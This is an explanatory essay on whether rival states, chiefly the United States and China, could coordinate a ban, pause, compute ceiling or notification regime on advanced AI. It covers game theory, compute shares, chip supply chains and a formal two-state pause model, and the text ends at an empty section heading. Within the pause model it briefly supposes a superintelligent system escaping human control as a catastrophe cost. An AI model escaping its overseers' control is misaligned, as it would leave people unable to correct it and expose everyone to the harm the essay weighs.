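# Coordinating restraint on transformative AI in a multipolar world

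## What a multipolar world and restraint on AI mean

Restraint on artificial intelligence between states means an agreement in which governments limit what AI they build, or how they use it, on condition that others do the same. No agreement between the leading powers yet limits how capable their AI systems may be. The nearest recent step came out of Chinese president Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026. China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026). The summit closed without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

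Many people expect rival powers to get little further than this. Several strong states with different values and little trust in one another would have to hold back, and each could lose a great deal by stopping while another carried on. That expectation combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false. Separating them requires defining "superintelligence", "restraint" and "multipolar", which all have more than one meaning.

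### Transformative AI, AGI and ASI

Transformative AI is AI that would change the economy and the balance of power at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals human reasoning in all areas. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work.

Transformative AI is defined by its effects, while AGI and ASI are defined by their abilities. A system that outperformed people only at weapons design or AI research might upset the balance of power without being an AGI, and an AGI that cost too much to run might change little. Governments care mostly about effects, but an agreement has to limit something inspectors can observe before those effects occur, which means a system's abilities or the resources used to build it.

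A bill that U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026 mixes general ability with dangerous capability. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that it would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or is capable of destroying humanity. A narrow system good enough at designing viruses could meet the second criterion without meeting the first.

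Official US terminology can also mislead. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in place of "artificial intelligence". The order defines the term by pointing to the existing definition of AI in US law, which covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set (quoted in full in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The order left existing legal definitions unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*), but it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new one for Congress (Inside the Suits, 2026, *The government stops saying AI*).

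So "Super Intelligence" means all AI rather than ASI, which matters when reading diplomatic texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on the September deal. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", and the Chinese State Council announced a channel for "AI incidents". The two countries had opened talks about AI in general, although the American wording could be misread as referring to machines that surpass people. The ban in the Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, does concern ASI.

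### Five kinds of restraint

"Restraint" covers measures that require very different things of states. States could warn each other of accidents even if they never agree to ban ASI.

A ban rules out a kind of AI altogether. The Sanders–Casar bill is one example, though as a proposed American law it would bind only the United States. The ban would be permanent, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), and the bill would require a new Department of Artificial Intelligence to work with the State Department on international agreements for the same purpose. A state that accepts a ban permanently gives up whatever benefits a controllable ASI might have brought, including medical, economic and military gains. It may also lose useful systems well short of ASI, because these could have one of the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" the bill would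 forbid, which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify their own functions.

A pause stops work until some condition holds. The same bill would pause development of advanced AI until the new department existed and had issued safety rules. Every pause takes time, and its terms determine who loses the most. If everyone must stop at a fixed level of capability, the frontrunner (the state ahead) stops while a laggard (a state behind it) keeps advancing to that level, so the lead shrinks. If everyone must instead stop where they are, the laggard has agreed to stay behind for as long as the pause lasts. A country that pauses alone is the only one delayed, which is why, as Casar acknowledged, some in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement.

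A compute threshold limits the amount of computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and places extra duties on its developer. The Act allows developers to exceed this threshold, whereas a restraint agreement would prohibit them from doing so. Such a ceiling would greatly disadvantage a state whose strategy depends on having more chips than anyone else, but would not affect a state without enough chips to reach it. As training methods improve, the same computation yields a more capable model, so a fixed ceiling restrains capability less each year. To hold capability constant, negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling and renegotiate the agreement each time.

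Rules of conduct restrict what states do with AI but let them build what they like. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state that follows this rule gives up the speed it would have gained by automating the decision. A government that never meant to automate it gives up almost nothing, which helps explain why rivals can agree on the rule. A rule against AI that selects targets on an ordinary battlefield would require armies to give up far more.

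The lightest measure is a duty to notify, under which a state must tell others about an accident or a planned step. The incident channel of September 2026 is the closest example, though so far it provides a way to notify and not clearly a duty to do so. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models causes a serious incident. EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that, by mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. A state that notifies others keeps its capabilities but gives up some secrecy, because admitting a failure to a rival may reveal what its models can do and where its security is weak.

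### Many states, many systems, and the trap

In international relations, a pole is a state strong enough that the others must plan around it. A unipolar order has one pole, as the world arguably did after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when the United States had no equal. The Cold War order was bipolar, with two poles. A multipolar order has three or more, as Europe did before 1914, when Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Austria-Hungary all had to plan around one another. Polarity measures overall power, including armies, economies, populations and alliances, so a world could be multipolar while one or two states held nearly all the advanced AI.

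Writers on AI often use "multipolar" differently, to mean a world with many powerful AI systems and many parties controlling them. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay that uses the word this way, describes a spectrum. At the unipolar end, a single superintelligent system under one global authority keeps order through surveillance and enforcement. At the multipolar end, a varied network of AI agents, people and mixed entities cooperates through shared protocols and institutions. A world in which a handful of governments each run a national AI project falls somewhere in between.

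The number of states and the number of AI systems vary independently. Two superpowers could have millions of AI agents from hundreds of firms, or ten great powers could all depend on one company's model. An argument about why ten governments cannot agree is therefore little help in judging whether ten AI systems would keep one another in check, and vice versa.

A "multipolar trap" is a situation in which each party, by following its own interest, helps to bring about an outcome that all of them dislike, such as a race that no party wants but none can leave on its own. The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the phrase in a 2014 essay on coordination failures. Despite the name, a trap does not require many states or any AI. Two countries can fall into one, and so can fishing fleets that empty a shared sea. Having many parties does not make a trap inevitable either. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*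 lists such traps among the dangers of a world with many AI systems, yet favours exploring that world, partly because AI agents might find deals, negotiate them and make commitments easier to check.

### Two games

Game theory can describe the trap precisely, using two states, A and B. Each must either hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is how good the outcome is for A, and the second is how good it is for B. The numbers are illustrative, and only how they compare matters.

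The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two suspects. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both get shorter sentences if they both stay silent than if they both confess.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* on average from holding back and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from racing. Racing is worth one point more however much A trusts B, even if A is certain that B will keep its word.

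The stag hunt goes back to Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal, and those who stayed then go hungry.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here joint restraint is the best outcome for both. If A knows that B will hold back, A wants to hold back as well. But if A expects B to race, racing is the safer choice, since A then gets 2 instead of 0. The game thus has two stable outcomes, both holding back and both racing, because neither state gains by switching alone. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B holding back, so that mistrust means a low *p*. Holding back is worth 4*p* to A, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* +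 2. Holding back is therefore better only when *p* is above two thirds. A state that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, even though it wants joint restraint and thinks its rival will probably hold back.

In a stag hunt, good information about the other side can be enough to secure restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side is still tempted to defect (to break the agreement, openly or in secret) however well it knows the other, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of two points on a state that races while its rival holds back would cut the 4 in the first table to 2 and turn the game into a stag hunt.

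Which table fits AI depends on what a state expects to gain by winning alone. Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," Roll Call reported, and a leader who believes that will think the first table fits. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that he finds it hard to imagine people keeping control over AI that improves itself without limit, Giella reported. A government that shares his fear may value winning alone less than joint restraint, so its situation looks more like the second table.

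### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case for expecting no restraint runs as follows.

1. Several powers would have to hold back for restraint to work.
2. A power that would gain from joint restraint still races if it mistrusts the others.
3. Each further power makes agreement harder.
4. Differing values narrow the terms that all the powers can accept.
5. Verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, cannot fill the gap that mistrust leaves.

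Therefore restraint on transformative AI is unlikely.

According to this argument, governments will race even if they are not reckless and do not prefer a race. If they are in a stag hunt, where everyone would be better off stopping, they will still race because they mistrust each other. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, each would race even without mistrust.

In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a white paper from a 2018 strategy meeting at the Foresight Institute, Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues warned that an effort to keep AI "good" requires a shared idea of what good AI is. They wrote that a Western definition based on human rights would probably differ from a Chinese one, and suggested looking for definitions that do not rely on individual rights. Agreement therefore depends on how a definition is worded as much as on what each side believes, but a duty to report accidents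 requires less agreement about values than a joint account of what AI is for.

Politicians who want a deal have put much of their hope in verification. Representative Ro Khanna called in September 2026 for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", and Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, asked for an "enforceable" and "verifiable" deal. In the stag hunt, inspections would raise *p*. If backed by penalties, they could also reduce the gain from defecting.

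The premises depend on one another. If binding two states were enough, the difficulty of adding a third would hardly matter. If the terms were narrow and technical, governments with opposed ideas of a good society might still sign them. And if checks were reliable enough to raise each state's estimate that the others will comply above the threshold it requires, they would resolve the mistrust even among many rivals with little in common.

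## Which powers would have to be bound

The case against restraint starts from the premise that several powers would have to agree to hold back. How many depends on what the agreement would limit. An incident channel needs only the two governments it connects. A ceiling on the capability of the most advanced systems needs more, and people who call restraint hopeless usually have this kind of agreement in mind. A state is a necessary party to such a ceiling if the ceiling would fail without it, which can happen in four ways.

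### Four tests of a necessary party

An agreement would most clearly have to bind any state that can build the most capable systems itself. If such a state stays out, it can continue past the agreed limit while the others wait, and they will have given up their position for nothing.

A state may also supply something that builders need and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as chips, the machines that make chips, electricity or sites for data centres. A supplier's cooperation can make a would-be builder's unnecessary, because a country that cannot get chips does not need to promise to forgo them. The members need to control only one link in the supply chain, provided it has no substitute, because a builder needs every link.

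Other countries could also shelter developers who leave a country that has accepted limits. Local law would rarely stop them. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed the rules of twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found that only the European Union requires the developer of a general-purpose model to have it evaluated. Staff might well move too, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). Developers would have more difficulty finding a very large number of chips abroad.

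Finally, a state may be able to block enforcement. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them. The veto is a limited obstacle, though. The Council could never act against the United States or China, so those two would have to hold each other to a deal by other means. Russia's veto would matter if a third country broke the deal, but even then the countries that make chips could stop selling them to that country without a Council vote.

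Applied to the position in December 2026, the tests give these results:

| | Builds leading systems | Supplies a scarce input | Could shelter developers | Holds a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes: chip designs, cloud capacity | Yes | Yes |
| China | Yes, some months behind | Yes: rare earths | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | No | In part: skilled staff, few chips | No |
| Brazil | No | No | Barely: electricity, few chips | No |
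| Russia | No | No | In part: energy, few chips | Yes |
| EU and UK | Not singly, perhaps together | Yes, mainly through the Netherlands | In part | Yes: France and the UK |
| Gulf states | No | In part: money, energy, sites | Yes, while imported chips arrive | No |
| Taiwan | No | Yes: chip fabrication and packaging | Little | No |
| Japan | No | Yes: chipmaking materials and machines | In part | No |
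| South Korea | No | Yes: memory | In part | No |
| Netherlands | No | Yes: lithography machines | In part | No |

### Two builders with very unequal resources

An often-cited estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, is that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China 15 per cent, based on clusters of AI chips as of May 2025. A newer estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published on October 27, 2026, covers the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022. It puts 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The difference between 75 and 72 per cent does not show a decline in the American share, because the newer figure draws on customs records and the older one on a list of clusters. If anything, the American share is growing. The United States took 78 per cent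 of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many are weaker models.

Officials on each side give different figures. Treasury secretary Bessent put the American share of global computing power at about 60 per cent in 2025 and forecast 80 per cent by 2028, according to IANS's *US to hold 80 pc of global computing power* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, reported that Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering put the split at 46 per cent American and 21 per cent Chinese, and expects China to reach 30 per cent by 2030. Wu's figures are for "global computing capacity", which may include much besides AI chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) also cautions that figures for verified Chinese systems are a lower bound, because China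 discloses so little. These disagreements affect the size of the American lead over China but not the order of the two countries. Abecassis and colleagues put the whole EU at 5 per cent.

The list of builders is just as short. Schwab and colleagues set the frontier threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, as a 2025 Californian law does. By July 30, 2026, no developer based in any of their twenty jurisdictions had reached it, though France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere were borderline cases. In Poleg's breakdown of Epoch AI's model database, the United States and China account for nearly all the computation used for frontier models.

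### Far behind in chips, months behind in models

One data centre gives a sense of how far China trails the United States in AI computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a campus in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest AI sites in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much heat each building could remove, and therefore how much power its servers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were installed. They concluded that the site holds about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent in computing power to 81,000 Nvidia H100s. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. The estimate is uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100 equivalents, but even the top of that range is only an eighth of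 Colossus 2. Epoch AI's researchers expect the site to stay far behind until at least 2028.

China's models are much closer. Most of the leading ones are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the learned numbers that make them up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to measure how much earlier a closed model matched the score of each leading open one. The lag peaked at nearly ten months around the Chinese model DeepSeek V3, in December 2024. It has since narrowed to between two and three and a half months, as Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z AI began releasing models close behind the leaders. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. The lag also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag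 of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. These comparisons also leave out anything a laboratory has built but not released.

Rapid growth in computing power partly explains why a large gap in resources can mean only a short lag. If everyone's effective computing power grows by a factor *G* each year, a follower with 1/*R* of the leader's power reaches the leader's present level after log *R* / log *G* years. Stanford HAI (2026) estimated that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If better methods also cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, *G* is about 10, and China's sevenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of only ten months.

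The measured lag is even shorter, because national totals are a poor guide to how much computation goes into any one model. The totals count every AI chip, but most AI computing power probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI. By the arithmetic above, a four-month lag means only that the best American developer put about twice as much computation into its model as the best Chinese developer did. A country with a tenth of the world's computing power could stay that close by concentrating what it has.

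Horinger is another example. At a third of its peak speed, the site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. Colossus 2 could do it in a day and a half, a real advantage for researchers who want to try many ideas, but both sites can cross that threshold. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reported that Chinese developers still do most of their frontier training on Nvidia chips, even though domestic chips now have over half the Chinese market.

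Chinese developers also use computing power that isn't counted in China's share. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports an estimate that they will have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. For comparison, Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of some 2 million, so rented chips could add half as much again. Followers can also copy leaders by reading published research, training on the outputs of stronger models, and skipping the experiments that failed. Careful work replaces some hardware too. Stanford HAI notes that the open model OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better selection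 of its training data.

China might not keep up this pace. In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved simultaneously against smuggling, foreign rentals and training on the outputs of American models. The commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pictures the American lead growing to nine months, from between three and six. Epoch AI also estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together. But even with a nine-month American lead, China would be a necessary party to any agreement on restraint. If the United States stopped at some level of capability and China did not, China would pass that level within a year. The chip shortage limits how widely China can use a powerful model more than it limits China's ability to build one.

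### India, Brazil, Russia and the Gulf

None of the other rising powers is in this position. *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) puts the budget of India's main programme, the IndiaAI Mission, at about $1.14 billion. That is less than a fifth of the $6.4 billion cost that Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives for that one Chinese site. The mission pays for shared computing facilities and supports private firms such as Sarvam AI, which builds models for Indian languages. India also depends on imported chips and is short of people with advanced AI skills.

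Singh and Sengupta use a simple formula to show why money for models alone does not solve this. A country's control over its models is

*M* = min{1, 1 − e^(−*ax*) + *θDC*}

Here *x* is direct spending on models, *a* is how productively the country spends it, *D* and *C* are its capacities in data and computing on a scale from 0 to 1, and *θ* is how much the two reinforce each other. Direct spending has diminishing returns. The last term multiplies data by computing, so a country with plenty of data but few chips gets little from it. They judge India's control over models to be weaker than its position in data, computing or standards.

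In 2024, Brazil's government announced an AI plan worth about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) through 2028. It covers a large public supercomputer, Portuguese-language models and AI in public services. Brazil matters more as a rule-maker than as a developer, and Schwab and colleagues note that it is legislating ahead of several G7 members. Russia has two serious developers, the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex, whose models serve mostly Russian speakers. Sanctions since 2022 have prevented both from legally buying the best chips. Russia's claim to take part in negotiations rests on its UN Security Council veto and nuclear weapons rather than its AI.

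The Gulf states are the most plausible refuge for a developer that wants to leave. They have capital, cheap energy and governments that want the business. Saudi Arabia has set up a state-backed company, HUMAIN, to build Arabic models, and the United Arab Emirates is building a sovereign cloud with Microsoft and the local firm Core42. But the chips in those data centres come from abroad, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. An American government that had accepted a ceiling could bind those five by domestic law, wherever their chips were, and could refuse to license further chip exports. It would have less control over chips that Gulf companies already owned.

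### The suppliers

An agreement can do without the consent of most countries because they depend on a few suppliers for advanced AI chips. Epoch AI tracks three scarce components that these chips require: logic wafers from Taiwan's TSMC, a form of packaging that TSMC also provides, and high-bandwidth memory, most of which comes from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. Making the wafers requires extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, for which MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists a single supplier, ASML of the Netherlands. Japanese firms provide specialised chemicals and much of the other equipment. Neither India nor Brazil could replace TSMC if it alone refused an order.

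China is the only country trying to rebuild the whole chain at home, and it is far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's 2026 output of computing power at roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But China has some 90 per cent of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. It also has the electricity, and Tian and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe a vast expansion of power generation that could help it narrow the gap.

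So the suppliers are necessary, but not in the same way as the two builders. They would have to give up sales but not any AI of their own, and if one wavered, another that held firm could make up for it. Taiwan is the most important supplier, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory and would not sign a treaty with it as a state, so Taiwan would have to take part through company commitments or an arrangement with Washington. Refusing to sell more chips would also not affect those already in use, equivalent to about 17 million H100s by Stanford HAI's figures.

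### Could AI itself become multipolar?

More powers would have to be bound if more countries reached the frontier. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, argued in 2026 that the AI race may become multipolar, citing four trends. Military spending is supporting AI industries in places such as the EU, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine. Technology companies are moving closer to their own governments, which worries foreign customers. Those customers are looking for suppliers they can control. Investors increasingly doubt that the enormous spending on frontier models will pay off, so a fall in the market could shift attention to cheaper models that are good enough.

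In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal takes the opposite view, that AI is now bipolar and middle powers' hope of controlling their own chips, data centres and models may be a "pipe dream". If better models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, computing power and capital, the followers will fall behind, and if AI systems then speed up AI research, the followers will never catch up.

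Chatham House and Segal disagree less than it seems. Chatham House divides the AI race into three: to reach the frontier, to spread AI through the economy, and to find uses for it. Its case for new competitors is mostly about the second and third, and it accepts that the United States and China remain firmly ahead in the first. A country can win a large share of the market for military drones or hospital software without training a model that a ceiling would restrict. Segal's description is therefore the relevant one for deciding which powers to bind, and the evidence of late 2026 favours it. The American share of new computing power is rising, and nobody outside the two leading countries has crossed 10²⁶. The best reason to doubt that this will last is a possible collapse in investment, which would slow the leaders most.

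A joint project is more plausible than many national ones. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a middle-sized economy probably cannot overcome the barriers alone. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cluster to run it on $20.6 billion. But training costs the same whether a model serves ten million people or a billion, so countries gain a great deal by sharing it. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, which together would be several times the size of Horinger. To pool them for a single model, the members would have to agree on who ran it and who got to use it first. If they did so to escape dependence on Washington and Beijing, they would become a third builder, and a ceiling would be harder to agree on.

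### What cheaper training and downloadable models change

Reaching the frontier gets more expensive every year, which keeps the number of leaders small, but reaching any fixed level of capability gets cheaper, so more states can do it over time. If the cost of matching the $6.6 billion run of 2028 fell by two-thirds each year, it would be about $730 million in 2030 and $240 million in 2031. India could then pay for it out of a programme the size of its present one.

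The number of necessary parties therefore depends on how the ceiling works. If it is set at today's best systems, two builders have to hold back at the start, and each year a few more countries become able to break it. Hardware is already less of an obstacle to breaking it than it sounds. According to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), more than sixty very large AI data centres were running or under construction by July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents. The average one could repeat Horinger's three-week run in about nine days. Only three are in China and most of the rest are in the United States, so for now the two countries could close off most of this capacity themselves. That will become harder as the computation needed falls and smaller sites become sufficient.

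A country that can download a model does not have to train one, although copying a model does not make the country able to build frontier models itself. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible while open models make the old tasks cheap. But if models become dangerous at a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help design a virus, an open model that reaches that level is dangerous even if better closed models exist. Once a model is released, nobody can recall the copies, so a restriction would have to bind everyone with enough chips to run it, rather than only the developer and its government.

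This gives the two leaders a shared reason to agree on releases early, while they still control the decision. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies in the leading states to press for an end to open releases as the models grow more dangerous. They mean this as a warning to countries that plan to rely on open models. An end to open releases would help a restraint agreement by keeping the number of parties small.

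### Two AI powers in a multipolar world

In late 2026, the world is arguably multipolar in the ordinary political sense. India has the largest population of any country and a nuclear arsenal, Russia can veto UN Security Council resolutions and threaten other states, and Europe is wealthy enough to act independently. Advanced AI has only two poles, and one has about seven times the computing power of the other. People who expect restraint to fail because there are too many powers tend to assume that AI is multipolar because world politics is.

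A ceiling on the most capable AI systems would require only two powers to stop doing something they can do now. A handful of suppliers would also have to turn down customers, and the Gulf states would have to turn away developers, but these are much smaller concessions than giving up a lead. India, Brazil and Russia could stay outside the deal for some years without being able to wreck it, as long as they did not get large numbers of AI chips.

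Rules of conduct would have to bind more states, because they apply to weapons and armies. Xi and Biden's 2024 promise to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands would be much more valuable if all nine nuclear-armed states made it. Those states include Russia, India, Pakistan and North Korea, any of which could hand launch decisions to an unreliable automated system without having a frontier model.

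## When holding back is in a state's own interest

Trust can lead the United States and China to cap the most capable AI only if each would rather join a halt than keep racing after the other stops. Opponents of a moratorium often argue as if neither would. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned in October 2025 that a unilateral halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China", but this is an objection to stopping alone, not to a joint halt.

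Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to find out when a joint pause on ASI would serve both. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so they have a stake in the answer. Their algebra is easy to check, though, and it is correct. Most of the disputable points are in the assumptions.

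### A model of two states

Each state either races or pauses. A state that pauses stops temporarily to make its AI as safe as possible and then carries on, so somebody builds ASI in the end even if both pause. Five quantities decide which choice is better:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth. At Δ = 0 the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing.
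- The cost of losing control, *C*, falls on both states if the winner's ASI escapes human control.
- Uncertainty, σ, reflects how little anyone knows about what building ASI takes. When σ is small, the state in front almost always wins. When it is large, the other has a real chance.
- The safety level, *s*, is the chance that the winner keeps control. It is 1 for a state that paused and 0.85 for one that raced.

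The 15 per cent risk from racing is a judgement. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are closer to 5 per cent, but that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers in a large survey put the chance of disasters on that scale at 10 per cent or more.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival pauses improves its position by 1 − *s*, or 0.15, on the same scale as the gap. State *i*, facing state *j*, can then expect a payoff of

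*EU* = Pr(*i* wins) × [*s*ᵢ − (1 − *s*ᵢ)*C*] + Pr(*i* loses) × [*s*ⱼ(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*ⱼ)*C*]

The first bracket is the value of winning, which is 1 if control holds and −*C* if it fails. The second is the value of losing, which depends on how careful the rival was. With *W* = 1, a government at *C* = 0 considers an uncontrolled ASI exactly as bad as a rival's victory. At *C* = 1, it considers an uncontrolled ASI worse than a rival's victory by the same amount that a rival's victory is worse than its own.

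Setting the payoffs from pausing and racing equal gives the value of *C* above which a state should pause. Let *Q* be the state's chance of losing when both make the same choice (1 − *P* for the frontrunner, *P* for the laggard), and let *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ. If the rival pauses, the state should pause when

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *Q* − 1

If the rival races, it should pause when

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *Q* − 1

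### What the numbers mean

Take *s* = 0.85, σ = 0.2 and *W* = 1, so that the loser gets nothing. *B* is then 0.75, and the thresholds are as follows.

| | *C* needed to pause if the rival pauses | *C* needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Frontrunner, gap of 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 1.57 | 3.63 |

When two states are evenly matched, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe victory if both pause. Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning to 68 per cent, but 15 per cent of those victories end in catastrophe. The extra chance is worth the risk only if *C* is below 0.76, where *C* is how much worse losing control is than losing the race, as a share of the gap between losing and winning. A government can therefore prefer a joint pause without thinking extinction infinitely bad.

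Pausing is much harder to justify when a rival races, because the pausing state's chance of winning drops to 32 per cent and it is still exposed to the rival's recklessness. Pausing then makes sense only above 2.16.

When the gap is 0.2, a third larger than the 0.15 a state gains by racing alone, the frontrunner wins 73 per cent of the time if both states pause. Racing would add little to its chance of winning and would make the outcome more dangerous. Its threshold is −0.05, so it should join a pause even if it thinks a runaway ASI would be no worse than a rival's victory. The laggard would win only 27 per cent of the time under a joint pause but 44 per cent if it raced alone, so it should join only if it puts *C* above 1.57.

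Roussel and colleagues sort the possible results into four worlds. In "safe harmony", both states pause and neither wants to change. In "trust", joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, so the game is a stag hunt. In "subversion", the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. In "preemption", both race, and the prisoner's dilemma is one case.

At parity, the two states race when *C* is below 0.76, face a trust problem between 0.76 and 2.16, and pause in harmony above that. With a gap of 0.2, there is no range where trust is the problem: both race below 0.70, the laggard races alone between 0.70 and 1.57, and both pause above 1.57. With these settings, trust is the obstacle only when the gap is under about 0.12. At larger gaps, a laggard that refuses to pause may be following its own interest, in which case better information about the frontrunner's intentions would not change its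 decision.

### A pause can move the lead

The frontrunner's very low threshold is hard to reconcile with American politics. The United States is ahead, so by this reasoning it should be the easier of the two to persuade, yet its president talks about winning. One reason may be that the model keeps the gap between the two countries fixed during a joint pause, whereas a fixed cap on capability would shrink it.

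The formula can be adapted to this case. Suppose a joint pause closes a gap of 0.2 completely. The frontrunner's chance of winning under the pause falls from 73 to 50 per cent, and the *C* it needs to join rises from −0.05 to about 1.75. The laggard prefers this pause to racing because it has better odds. Both states should accept an intermediate pause, which shrinks the gap by about a third, to 0.13, once *C* exceeds 0.50. The terms of a pause can therefore matter as much as how frightened the two governments are, and terms that seem fair to one side may keep the other out.

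Two other assumptions make restraint look easier than it may be. The model uses 1 − *s* for both the risk that a racing state accepts and the advantage it gains, so a leader who thinks racing is less dangerous must also think it is less useful. If racing still gave an advantage of 0.15 but carried a risk of only 5 per cent, the threshold at parity would rise from 0.76 to about 4.3. The model also assumes that the only downside of pausing is a lower chance of winning, but a government that expects AI to speed up medicine and economic growth would count every year of delay as a loss.

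### Most powers are laggards

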